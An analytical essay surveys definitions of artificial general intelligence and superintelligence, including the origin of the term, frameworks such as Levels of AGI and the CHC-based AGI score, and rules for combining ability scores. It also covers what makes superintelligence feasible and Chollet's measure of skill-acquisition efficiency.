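# Definitions of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, and whether superintelligence is feasible: the arguments that do not rest on Nick Bostrom

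## The terms, their origin and three meanings of "feasible"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly human ability across a wide range of mental tasks. Superintelligence (ASI) is an AI system far above human ability across nearly all mental tasks. Both terms contrast with narrow systems, which are good at one kind of task, such as playing chess. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports in *AGI*, a short survey of definitions, that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek have all said they intend to build AGI. These companies do not all mean the same thing by the term. The best-known case for superintelligence is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), but people had already been arguing about machines more intelligent than themselves for about half a century.

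### Where the word came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about arms races. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, argued that self-replicating molecular factories, or a military production system run entirely by AI, would push rival states to arm first and strike first. Gubrud defined this AI by the work it could take over. It would rival or surpass the human brain "in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and be usable "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind, such as running a mine, piloting an aircraft or planning a battle. It did not have to be conscious or work like a brain.

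*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes this definition without the words "industrial or military". Gubrud was asking when a state could do without its workers and soldiers. Burnell and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, want to compare AI systems with human cognition, and the shortened version makes Gubrud sound closer to that project than the original does.

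Nobody in AI research seems to have noticed the paper. In 2001 or 2002 (accounts differ), the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book by people who still hoped to build machines with broad abilities, while most of the field worked on one task at a time. Their working title was "Real AI", which was bound to annoy other researchers. Goertzel emailed friends to ask for a better title, and Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence".

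The obvious alternative was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, gives two reasons against it. It implies that existing programs are weak, which doesn't fit Deep Blue, IBM's champion chess computer. The philosopher John Searle had also already used the phrase for a thesis about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "General" also appealed because it echoed the "g factor", psychologists' name for the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

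The book's own definition, which Burnell and colleagues reproduce, requires a system with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied problems in varied contexts and can learn to deal with problems that were unknown to it when it was built. The definition does not mention human beings. A system could meet Gubrud's definition by replacing people in every job that existed in 1997 but fail this one if it could not learn a job invented in 1998.

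In Google DeepMind's podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg recalls proposing the term as the name of a field of study. People online then began to ask when "we" would have AGI, as if it were a kind of machine, and that use needed a definition that nobody had supplied. Legg now thinks this was perhaps a mistake. Goertzel meanwhile built up the field, with a first workshop in Bethesda in 2006 and yearly conferences from 2008. Goertzel told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that the field was deliberately kept neutral between approaches. This neutrality brought in researchers who had been hiding their interest for fear of ridicule, but it did not make the term's meaning any more precise.

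### Generality and level

Talk of "human-level AI" mixes two scales. Generality is how many kinds of task a system can do, and level is how well it does them. A pocket calculator is narrow but superhuman, because it multiplies faster and more accurately than any person and does almost nothing else. The first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word from huge quantities of text) were general but weak. They could attempt a translation, a sum or a poem on request, but they wrote badly and got simple things wrong.

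The two scales, generality and performance, come from Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article about how the meaning of the word has shifted. Musser interviewed Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, who takes generality alone as the test and so holds that AGI arrived when machines acquired language. Someone who also requires human-level performance will put the date later, though the two may agree on every fact about the machines. Agüera y Arcas also complains that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, or when they are asking whether a system is conscious, which neither scale measures.

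Generality comes in degrees. Goertzel considers the word "general" problematic for this reason, since every real system, including a human being, will be better at some kinds of problem than others. Level is also hard to pin down, because one system can perform at different levels on different tasks. In late 2025 Legg described AI systems that could handle about 150 languages but had trouble counting the lines that met at a point in a diagram. This pattern, far above human level on some tasks and below it on others, is a jagged profile, and it makes it hard to give a yes-or-no answer to whether a system has reached human level. Superintelligence requires both high generality and a high level, so calculators, chess programs and other narrow systems do not amount to it, however many there are, unless someone can join them into a system that covers nearly everything.

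### What a definition has to settle

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions of AGI in current use. They differ because anyone who defines AGI has to choose which tasks count, which humans to compare the system with, what share of the tasks is enough, which tools each side may use, what the performance may cost, and whether to judge the model alone or the whole system around it.

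Some authors take the tasks from psychology. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Others take them from the economy, as OpenAI did in its 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Definitions also differ on whether to include physical work. METR excludes it from its working definition, so being unable to do a plumber's job would not count against a system that could do a lawyer's.

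How high a definition sets the bar depends heavily on which humans it uses for comparison. Legg compares AI systems with what people can typically do, because a higher bar would exclude many people whom we consider generally intelligent. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing them with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The most demanding of these definitions, which Sarma and colleagues take from recent forecasting models, requires a system to match or beat the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task, a standard that almost no human could meet in even one field.

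The definitions differ on the share of tasks required. OpenAI requires "most" and METR "the vast majority". Legg requires all the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, so a system that fails at any of them is not AGI. A system with uneven abilities could therefore meet OpenAI's definition years before it met Legg's.

The tools a system can use, and where its boundaries are drawn, affect what a test measures. If a system can search the internet, Burnell and colleagues point out, a test of its memory for historical events becomes a test of its ability to search. At a minimum, the people it is compared with should have the same tools. But modern AI products come with a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions, and outsiders often cannot separate the model from the harness. Burnell and colleagues would therefore judge the whole system. They accept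 that the same model then counts as more intelligent when somebody writes a better harness for it, which is awkward because we would not normally say that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

Definitions leave limits on cost and other resources unstated more often than any other choice. The demanding standard of the best professionals applies to a system "given adequate resources", with no limit on what those may be. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the whole internet or use vast computing power on simple queries. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence*, an overview from the engineering association, counts efficient learning among the disputed criteria. A system that needs a million dollars of electricity to do an afternoon's bookkeeping shows that a machine can do the work, but it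 is too expensive to replace bookkeepers.

These choices can shift a forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues report a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Both dates predate the advances of the last three years, and I would not rely on either. The 69-year gap between them is more informative, because the two questions sound so alike. Definitions don't explain every disagreement, though. Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, the same data and the same definition still reach very different conclusions. Better machines have not ended the confusion either. When OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived, Musser answered that by some older definitions it had arrived several years earlier, and that by others it still lacked essential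 parts.

### Possible, attainable, fast

"Feasible" is as slippery as "AGI". Someone who calls superintelligence feasible may be making any of three claims:

- It is possible in principle: no law of physics, logic or computation forbids it.
- It is attainable: some route leads to it with money, energy, computing power and time that people could actually assemble.
- It would come fast: once AI systems reached roughly human ability, they would go far beyond it within months or a few years.

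Superintelligence might turn out to be like a crewed voyage to another star, which is possible in principle because it breaks no law of nature, but which nobody has shown to be attainable.

An engineer might accept that superintelligence is possible in principle because the brain is a physical organ and evolution had no reason to produce the best possible one. The same engineer may also think that each gain in ability takes more research than the last, that large experiments tie up machines for months, and that chip factories take years to build. The engineer may therefore expect superintelligence to arrive, if at all, after a century of slow improvement. This engineer can consistently accept the first claim, leave the second open and deny the third.

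Superintelligence can come fast only if it is attainable, and it is attainable only if it is possible. A proof that it is impossible would therefore refute all three claims, while a good argument against speed would leave the other two unaffected. An argument that it is possible, however, does not establish that it is attainable or will come fast. Goertzel's remark to Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point" is a reason to think that something above that level could exist, but it does not show how or when it could be built.

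Writers have mixed the three meanings from the start. Within a few paragraphs, Gubrud noted that electronic components pass signals a million times faster than neurons, cited an extrapolation that computers would match brains for the same money within a few decades, and described the idea that AI systems would then improve themselves and produce "an explosion of intelligence". The first point concerns what is possible. The second concerns what is attainable, but only for hardware. The third concerns speed, and a reader can accept the other two and reject it.

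"Fast" here refers only to how quickly AI systems improve. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the moment when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from its wide deployment and its effects on society. American factories adopted electric power two to four decades before productivity gains appeared across the sector. So an economist who expects AI to change the labour market slowly may not disagree with a computer scientist who expects AI systems to improve quickly.

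### Bostrom's case, and arguments that do not need it

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all ...", as worded in the biographical article *Nick Bostrom*. The definition specifies only the intellect's generality and level of ability, not its goals, how quickly it developed, or whether it is a machine. The statistician I. J. Good had defined an "ultraintelligent machine" similarly in 1965.

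The book adds much to this definition, and three of the additions matter here because the case for feasibility does not depend on them. One is a division of superintelligence into three forms, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best on problems that split into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. The division is useful vocabulary, but it is not evidence that any of these forms can exist.

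Another part is an equation for the speed of "takeoff", Bostrom's word for the passage from human level to superintelligence. It sets the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is the skilled effort that goes into improving it, and R is how strongly it resists improvement. Suppose the system does most of the work on itself, so that O rises in proportion to I. If R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If R falls in inverse proportion to I, growth is faster than exponential and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. If R rises in proportion to I, intelligence grows linearly. The equation therefore cannot settle whether takeoff would be fast without separate evidence about how R behaves.

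The last part is the thesis that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Pollock, in notes on *Superintelligence*, quotes a similar passage, where Bostrom warns that powerful intelligent systems may be "neither inherently good nor reliably wise". The thesis matters a great deal to whether a superintelligence would be dangerous, but has no bearing on whether one could be built.

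An argument is independent of Bostrom if its premises still stand without his book, whether or not it cites him. An economist might cite Bostrom for the definition of superintelligence but argue entirely from the falling price of computation, and the argument would be just as strong without the citation. Another writer might never mention the book but still depend on it, by assuming that AI becomes easier to improve as it nears human level when the only support for this is Bostrom's discussion of recalcitrance.

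Independence from Bostrom is easiest to show for arguments published before 2014. Good published in 1965. Ray Solomonoff, who founded the mathematical theory of prediction that underlies much later work on ideal agents, wrote about the pace of AI in 1985. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter, whom Goertzel described to Muehlhauser as strongly inspired by Solomonoff, had a chapter in the original AGI book and published a formal measure of intelligence with Legg in 2007. The philosopher David Chalmers set out an argument for an intelligence explosion in 2010. An early date does not quite guarantee independence, because Bostrom had been publishing articles on superintelligence since the late 1990s. Chalmers could have drawn on those, so his premises still have to be tested like anyone else's.

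## AGI as human-level mental ability

The most direct way to define AGI is to list what human minds can do and check whether a machine can do the same things. Legg's definition takes this approach, but it doesn't specify which tasks belong on the list or how well a machine must perform them. Since 2023, three groups of researchers have tried to answer these questions. Two of the groups share some authors, but the three frameworks produce different kinds of results. One gives a level, another a percentage, and the most recent a profile with no total.

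### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Legg and colleagues (2023), all of Google DeepMind, set out a framework called Levels of AGI in *Position*. They compared nine existing definitions and drew six principles from them. They judge a system by what it can do, not how it does it, so it need not be conscious or resemble a brain. They leave out physical tasks but require "metacognitive" ones, such as learning a new skill or recognising when to ask for help. They count what a system can do in a test even if nobody has deployed it, since otherwise a ban on AI lawyers would make a system count as less general without changing what it can do. They want systems tested on tasks that people value outside the laboratory, even where those are harder to score than a multiple-choice quiz.

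The other two principles are that a definition should cover both generality and performance, and that it should mark stages of progress toward AGI instead of a single endpoint. The resulting grid has two columns, narrow and general, and six rows for levels of performance.

| Level | Threshold | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | none | calculator software | people doing small jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
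| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | none |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5. Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

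The percentile is the share of a comparison group that the system outperforms, and the group consists of adults who have the skill in question. For writing English, Morris and colleagues would compare a system only with people who are literate and fluent in English. This makes the Competent level, set at the 50th percentile, harder to reach than it would be if the group included all adults. For translation from Finnish to Korean, the group is the small number of people who know both languages. No one is in the top half of the comparison group for every skill.

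A system's overall rating is the level it reaches on most tasks. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged that ChatGPT and its rivals were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, so they rated these models "Emerging AGI". Agüera y Arcas's view that language models are already AGI corresponds to Emerging, Legg's definition to Competent, and OpenAI's to Exceptional. People who disagree about whether AGI exists may therefore have different levels in mind. The framework defines superintelligence as the bottom right cell, which is both general and superhuman.

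The thresholds are hard to apply because Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks make up the general column or how many of them a system must master. They expect the required share to be very high but below 100%, since people can't do every task either. They don't propose a benchmark, but hope for a "living" one to which testers keep adding tasks. For now, a system that beats the median on 90% of one list of tasks and 60% of another has no definite level. Showing that a system is not an AGI is much easier, because a tester only has to find things that people can typically do and the system can't.

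Whoever writes the list of tasks also decides whose idea of valuable work counts. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) classes *Levels of AGI* among the "purportedly deflationary" accounts, which present a definition of AGI as only a common language for comparing systems. The scepticism in "purportedly" seems fair, because the principle about valued tasks requires someone to decide which tasks matter, while a common language for temperature requires no such decision about temperatures.

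The two columns have drawn a more specific objection. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that generality comes in degrees, so that sorting systems into narrow and general throws away information. They propose six steps of their own:

- G.0: the system can perform no task in any domain.
- G.1: it masters one task, as AlphaGo masters Go.
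- G.2: it masters a family of related tasks, as a Waymo self-driving car does with driving and navigation.
- G.3: it works across several domains that call on different abilities. They put ChatGPT-3.5 here.
- G.4: it works across the majority of human cognitive domains.
- G.5: it can do the entire range of human cognitive tasks.

The objection is right about the grid, though Morris and colleagues do define generality as a range of tasks, which is already a matter of degree. Even on the finer scale, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same step as ChatGPT-3.5, although it is much more capable and can operate a web browser. Years of progress can fit between "several domains" and "the majority", and measuring that progress requires a count of human cognitive domains, which again depends on the missing list.

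### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists the mental abilities an AGI needs. Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, wrote it with more than thirty co-authors. The paper defines AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". The comparison is with one person, so a system does not need the combined knowledge of a hospital's staff. It does not need hands either, because the definition covers only mental abilities.

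They base the list on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, or CHC, the leading account of how human mental abilities fit together. Psychologists developed it by giving many people a variety of tests and applying factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests whose scores rise and fall together. If people who do well at repeating a string of digits also tend to do well at repeating it backwards, the two tests probably draw on a shared ability. The theory arranges these abilities in three layers: dozens of narrow ones at the bottom, a smaller set of broad ones such as reasoning and memory above them, and general intelligence at the top. Almost all major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals have followed its design since around 2000.

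Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten broad abilities from the theory, weight each at 10%, and define AGI as a total score of 100%. They apply the scheme to OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
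| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Many of the tests are easy for people. The sample questions from Hendrycks and colleagues include whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread, and what the net force is on an object moving at constant velocity. The mathematics tests go up to calculus, so a good student could score as highly as a professional mathematician. Superhuman performance earns nothing extra, because no ability can contribute more than 10% of the total score. For example, GPT-5 gets one point for reading speed, although it reads far faster than any person.

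The narrower scores show where GPT-5 falls short. In on-the-spot reasoning, it gets two of the four points for induction (finding the rule behind a set of examples) and misses the single point for adaptation (working out an unstated sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong"). In long-term memory retrieval, it gets four of the six points for producing ideas and words fluently, but none of the four for avoiding hallucinations, which are confident false statements. In auditory processing, it gets full marks for transcribing speech but none for rhythm or musical judgement.

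Long-term memory storage is the only ability in which both models score zero. It covers learning something new and keeping it, such as a user's preferences, the plot of a film or the exact wording of a short text. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Khoja and Hiscott explain that models score zero because developers freeze them after training, so they don't learn from use and start each session afresh. Khoja also co-authored the definition.

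Users often don't notice the gap in models' long-term memory because developers work around it. A model can take in a very long text, so an engineer can give it an entire codebase every time instead of relying on it to remember the code from the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". Substituting working memory for long-term memory takes a lot of computing power, and they argue that it fails when a job requires weeks of accumulated experience. Letting a model search the internet similarly hides its inability to recall facts reliably. Forecasters may therefore mistake a system that relies on these workarounds for one that has the underlying ability.

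### The jagged profile since 2025

A system that scores 10 out of 10 for mathematics and 0 out of 10 for storing memories is an extreme example of the jagged profile. A person with those scores would have a medical condition. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that models do best where they can draw on vast amounts of training data, as in general knowledge, writing and mathematics.

The 57% score dates from 2025, and Hendrycks and colleagues list scores on their website only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so claims about later models need other evidence. In October 2025, Khoja and Hiscott tried to forecast how the remaining gaps would close. On a set of spatial reasoning problems, GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had scored 43.8% and GPT-5 70.8%, against a human average of 88.9%. On a test of keeping track of one's position in space, the same models scored 38.8% and 59.7%, also below the human average.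 The best models did only slightly better than chance at judging whether the events in a video were physically plausible. Khoja and Hiscott still expected ordinary engineering to close every gap except memory storage, which they thought would need a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024. Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. These estimates are one researcher's judgement and rely heavily on the improvement between two generations of models from one company.

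Results from September 2026 are higher but just as uneven. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (2026), published by the Chinese business site Huxiu, compared several scores of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had just released. The model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests operating a computer; 59.3% on complex professional tasks; and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which imitates office workflows. The comparison is only suggestive, because these benchmarks don't correspond to the ten abilities, and 41.4% on one test may be a better performance than 72.6% on another if people find the first much harder.

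Memory seems to remain a weak point. A second Huxiu article, *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra invents its own notation when it explores an unfamiliar environment and then discards it, so nothing carries over from one task to the next. Better software around the model can help within a task. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that the model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of learning in new environments, rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests. This looks like another contortion by Hendrycks and colleagues' standard, but Burnell and colleagues, who would judge the whole system, would have to count it as a real gain in ability.

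### Turning ten scores into one

Combining the scores into a single figure requires deciding how far strengths make up for weaknesses, and this choice greatly affects the result. GPT-5's scores, as percentages of the maximum for each ability and in the order of the table, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Three simple rules combine them as follows.

- The plain average is 570 / 10 = 57%. It treats a point gained in any ability as worth the same as a point gained in any other, so excellent mathematics can pay for missing memory.
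- The minimum is 0%. It assumes that strengths make up for nothing, and that a system is only as good as its worst ability.
- The geometric mean multiplies the ten numbers and takes the tenth root. Since one of the numbers is zero, the result is 0%. Under this rule doubling one score makes up for halving another, but no strength can make up for a complete absence.

Suppose an engineer gives GPT-5 a modest memory, worth 30 out of 100, and changes nothing else. The average rises from 57% to 60%, the minimum from 0% to 30%, and the geometric mean from 0% to about 54%. The change is a small improvement under the average, but it removes the main obstacle to AGI under the other two rules.

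The best rule for combining the scores depends on what the system is for. The average is a reasonable guide for a collection of short, separate jobs, such as translating a page, where forgetting everything overnight does little harm. A personal assistant with the same flaw would be close to useless, whatever its other strengths. Hendrycks and colleagues seem inconsistent on this point. They compare intelligence to an engine limited by its weakest component, which is an argument for something like the minimum, but they add the scores up. They acknowledge that a system could reach 90% with no long-term memory storage and still suffer from "amnesia", so they recommend publishing all ten scores with the total.

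Because no ability can score above 100, the average, the minimum and the geometric mean each reach 100 only when every ability does. The dispute over which to use is therefore about how far away AGI is, not what would count as reaching it, unless someone lowers the pass mark. Applied to the average, Khoja's threshold of 95%, for example, would admit a system that scores 100 on nine abilities and 50 on the tenth.

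Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the plain average and proposes to combine many rules instead of choosing one. The generalised mean of n scores is

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how much strengths can offset weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula is the plain average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which punishes low scores more severely, and as p falls without limit it approaches the minimum. Fourati calculates M(p) for all exponents between −1 and 1 and takes the average of the results. GPT-5 drops from 58% to 24% on this measure, and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%. (Fourati's plain average for GPT-5 is one point above the published total.)

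The direction of the correction is sensible, but the 24% figure is less reliable than the argument for it. Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5. Any list containing a zero has a geometric mean of zero, but Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of one millionth to keep the formula from breaking down. With the published scores, that floor gives about 15%, a floor of one thousandth about 31%, and a floor of one trillionth about 4%. None of these numbers reflects anything GPT-5 can do. The 24% also depends on the range of exponents. Nearly all of it comes from exponents between 0 and 1, and averaging over those alone would give roughly 45%.

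Fourati also points out that 24% is close to the score of about 18% that GPT-5 Pro, a stronger version of the model, got on a difficult set of reasoning puzzles. This is weak support, since the two percentages measure different things on different scales. A better argument comes from psychology. People who are good at one broad ability tend to be good at the others, and an extreme imbalance usually goes with some impairment. An average therefore hides relatively little about most people, but it can hide a lot about a machine, because machines' abilities have no such tendency to balance.

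The same problem recurs within individual abilities. GPT-5's 60% for auditory processing is itself a sum of points for transcription and a fairly natural voice, with no points for telling speech sounds apart, keeping a beat or judging music. When Fourati applies the geometric mean within each ability, the score for auditory processing falls to almost zero and the score for on-the-spot reasoning from 70% to 19%.

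### A profile in place of a score

Burnell and colleagues avoid the problem by not calculating a total score. Their March 2026 framework has ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each require several of the building blocks at once. The framework treats attention and social cognition as separate faculties, but not mathematics. It excludes speed because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections.

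Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier efforts, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, for covering too little of human cognition and for lacking robust comparisons with people. Hendrycks and colleagues use a "well-educated adult" as their standard, but nobody had given the same tests to a large group of such adults. Burnell and colleagues' own procedure has three stages.

1. Testers give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate that faculty and vary in format and difficulty. They should also be "held out", which means that the testers keep them secret so that no developer can train a model on them, and an independent party should check both tasks and results.
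2. A large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education does the same tasks, with the same instructions and the same tools.
3. For each faculty, the testers work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms.

The final result might be that a system beats 99% of people at problem solving and 20% at learning. Burnell and colleagues also want error margins on every figure, partly because the same system can give very different results in two attempts at the same task.

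Burnell and colleagues describe a few patterns to look for. A system below the human median in any faculty will probably struggle with some real situations. They write that a system above the median in all ten matches at least half of the sample, which is a little too generous because it need not be the same half each time. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten. They are related, so the share is larger, but it must still be less than half. Most people in the sample would therefore fail this standard, whereas Legg wanted one that ordinary people could meet. Even a system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties, the most demanding pattern, would need further scrutiny in Burnell and colleagues' view, because no sample captures the full range of human ability.

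The published profiles describe three hypothetical systems. To profile real systems, researchers first need tests, and few good ones existed for several faculties. On 17 March 2026 Google DeepMind opened a contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. In the announcement, Burnell and colleagues invited entrants to try their tests on leading models and promised results on 1 June. Scores from such a contest would show how models compare with one another, but a cognitive profile also requires testing a sample of people, which is slower and more expensive.

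### Whether human tests work on machines

All three frameworks rely on tests or categories that psychologists developed for people. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure, and a test that is valid for people may not be valid for machines. Morris and colleagues warned of this in 2023, two years before Hendrycks and colleagues adapted such tests, and wanted researchers to check whether psychological tests suit computers before building a benchmark from them.

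The simplest way for a test to fail is contamination. A student who answers a physics question correctly has probably learned some physics, but a model's training data may have included the question and its answer. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that companies sometimes train on material very similar to the tests, and they suggest rephrasing questions or writing new ones of the same kind. They also define each ability by a description of the task and treat success on any particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient, so evaluators can use new tests when old ones leak. Burnell and colleagues go further by proposing secret tests and independent checks. Together, these measures deal with contamination fairly well, provided that evaluators carry them out.

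It is harder to tell which ability a test has measured. Psychologists measure reasoning with Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete a pattern of shapes. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models do worse than most people when shown the pictures. When the same puzzles are described in words, the models score 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. The low score on the pictures therefore mainly reflects trouble interpreting images, and is little evidence of how well the models reason.

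GPT-5's AGI score is 43 points short of 100%. It loses ten of those points on visual and auditory processing, and six more on working memory tasks that involve images or sound. The two points it loses on induction may well have the same cause. More than a third of GPT-5's distance from AGI could therefore be due to trouble with seeing and hearing, which the scheme penalises under several headings. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that mental abilities are interdependent, and that tests of them will inevitably overlap. That is true, but it weakens the case for treating the ten scores as evidence of ten separate faults. Burnell and colleagues give a better answer by insisting that each faculty be tested in several formats, because the results would then show any gap between the picture version and the word version.

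The most basic form of the objection is that the list of abilities itself may not suit machines. Factor analysis finds abilities by looking at how people differ from one another, and machines need not differ in the same ways. GPT-4's scores are slight evidence that they don't. It got full marks for working memory with text and zero for on-the-spot reasoning. In people, working memory supports reasoning and limits how well they can do it, so a psychologist who saw only the memory score would have predicted a higher reasoning score.

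Burnell and colleagues respond by making a more modest claim. They look only at what a system accomplishes and do not assume that it works like a brain. They expect that some human faculties will turn out not to matter for machines, and that machines will have abilities with no human counterpart, such as a language model's ability to take in text without seeing it. On this reading, the list of faculties is a checklist that keeps testers from overlooking anything people can do, and it does not need to describe the structure of a machine's mind.

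If we accept this reply, a good result predicts less. Psychologists know from long experience roughly what a high score on a reasoning test implies about a person's performance elsewhere. Burnell and colleagues agree that those links have yet to be established for AI systems. Until they are, their profiles will be more useful for ruling AGI out than for confirming it. Even if the construct validity of the tests is in doubt, a system that cannot learn a colleague's name and remember it the next day lacks an ability that nearly every adult has.

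## AGI as efficient learning of new skills

A profile of abilities records what a system can do when tested, but not how it acquired those abilities. Two programs might both beat 90% of people at a new card game, one after an hour of practice and the other after thousands of years of simulated play. Burnell and colleagues' procedure would give both the same percentile. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) argued that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills. On this view, an AGI is a system that learns them about as efficiently as people do.

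### Buying skill

In people, skill is good evidence of intelligence. A strong chess player must have learned the game, using abilities that would also help with learning other things. IBM's engineers built Deep Blue's chess ability into it, and it could not have used that ability to learn anything else. Chollet thinks critics of AI have a point when they stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, though they are often accused of moving the goalposts. He attributes the intelligence behind a chess program to the people who wrote it.

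Developers can give a program skill through built-in knowledge, as IBM did, or through training data. Chollet describes a program that stores a huge number of situations from a video game, each with a good move, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With unlimited data, it could master any video game, but it would fail in situations unlike those it had stored. Chollet thought that the neural networks of the 2010s worked in much the same way. OpenAI Five, for example, beat top players of the game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

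### The measure as a ratio

Chollet defines intelligence as "the rate at which a learner turns its experience and priors into new skills", where priors are what the learner knows before it starts. Each task contributes

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks. Value is how much the evaluator cares about the task, and skill is the level the learner reaches. The other three terms come from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in something by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Let S be the shortest program that does the task well enough.

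- **Priors** are the share of S that the learner already has at the start. If S takes 1,000 bits to write from scratch but only 800 bits with the untrained learner to draw on, priors are 0.2.
- **Experience** is the useful information that practice offers, added up step by step and divided by the length of S. Each step counts only what the learner does not yet know. A slow learner, which needs the same lesson many times, therefore runs up a larger total, and the total can exceed 1.
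- **Generalisation difficulty** is the share of S still missing for someone who has both the untrained learner and the simplest program that would have done perfectly in practice. If the test is just more of the same, it is zero.

Suppose two learners take up a board game and reach the same skill. We set both that skill and the value of the task at 1. Both learners start with priors of 0.2, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.4. The quick learner needs 10 games of practice and the slow one needs 100. For simplicity, we assume each game adds 0.04 to experience as long as the learner still has something to learn from it.

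- Quick learner: 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.67
- Slow learner: 0.4 / (0.2 + 4.0) = 0.095

The quick learner scores seven times as high, although a match between them might end in a draw. A program whose author has written the whole solution into it may play better than either learner. Its priors are 1 and its experience is 0, but it has nothing left to work out, so its generalisation difficulty is 0 and so is its score.

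Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that produces something. The ratio can still guide the design of tests. A good test gives every solver roughly the same priors, sets tasks that nobody could have prepared for, and records how much evidence the solver needs.

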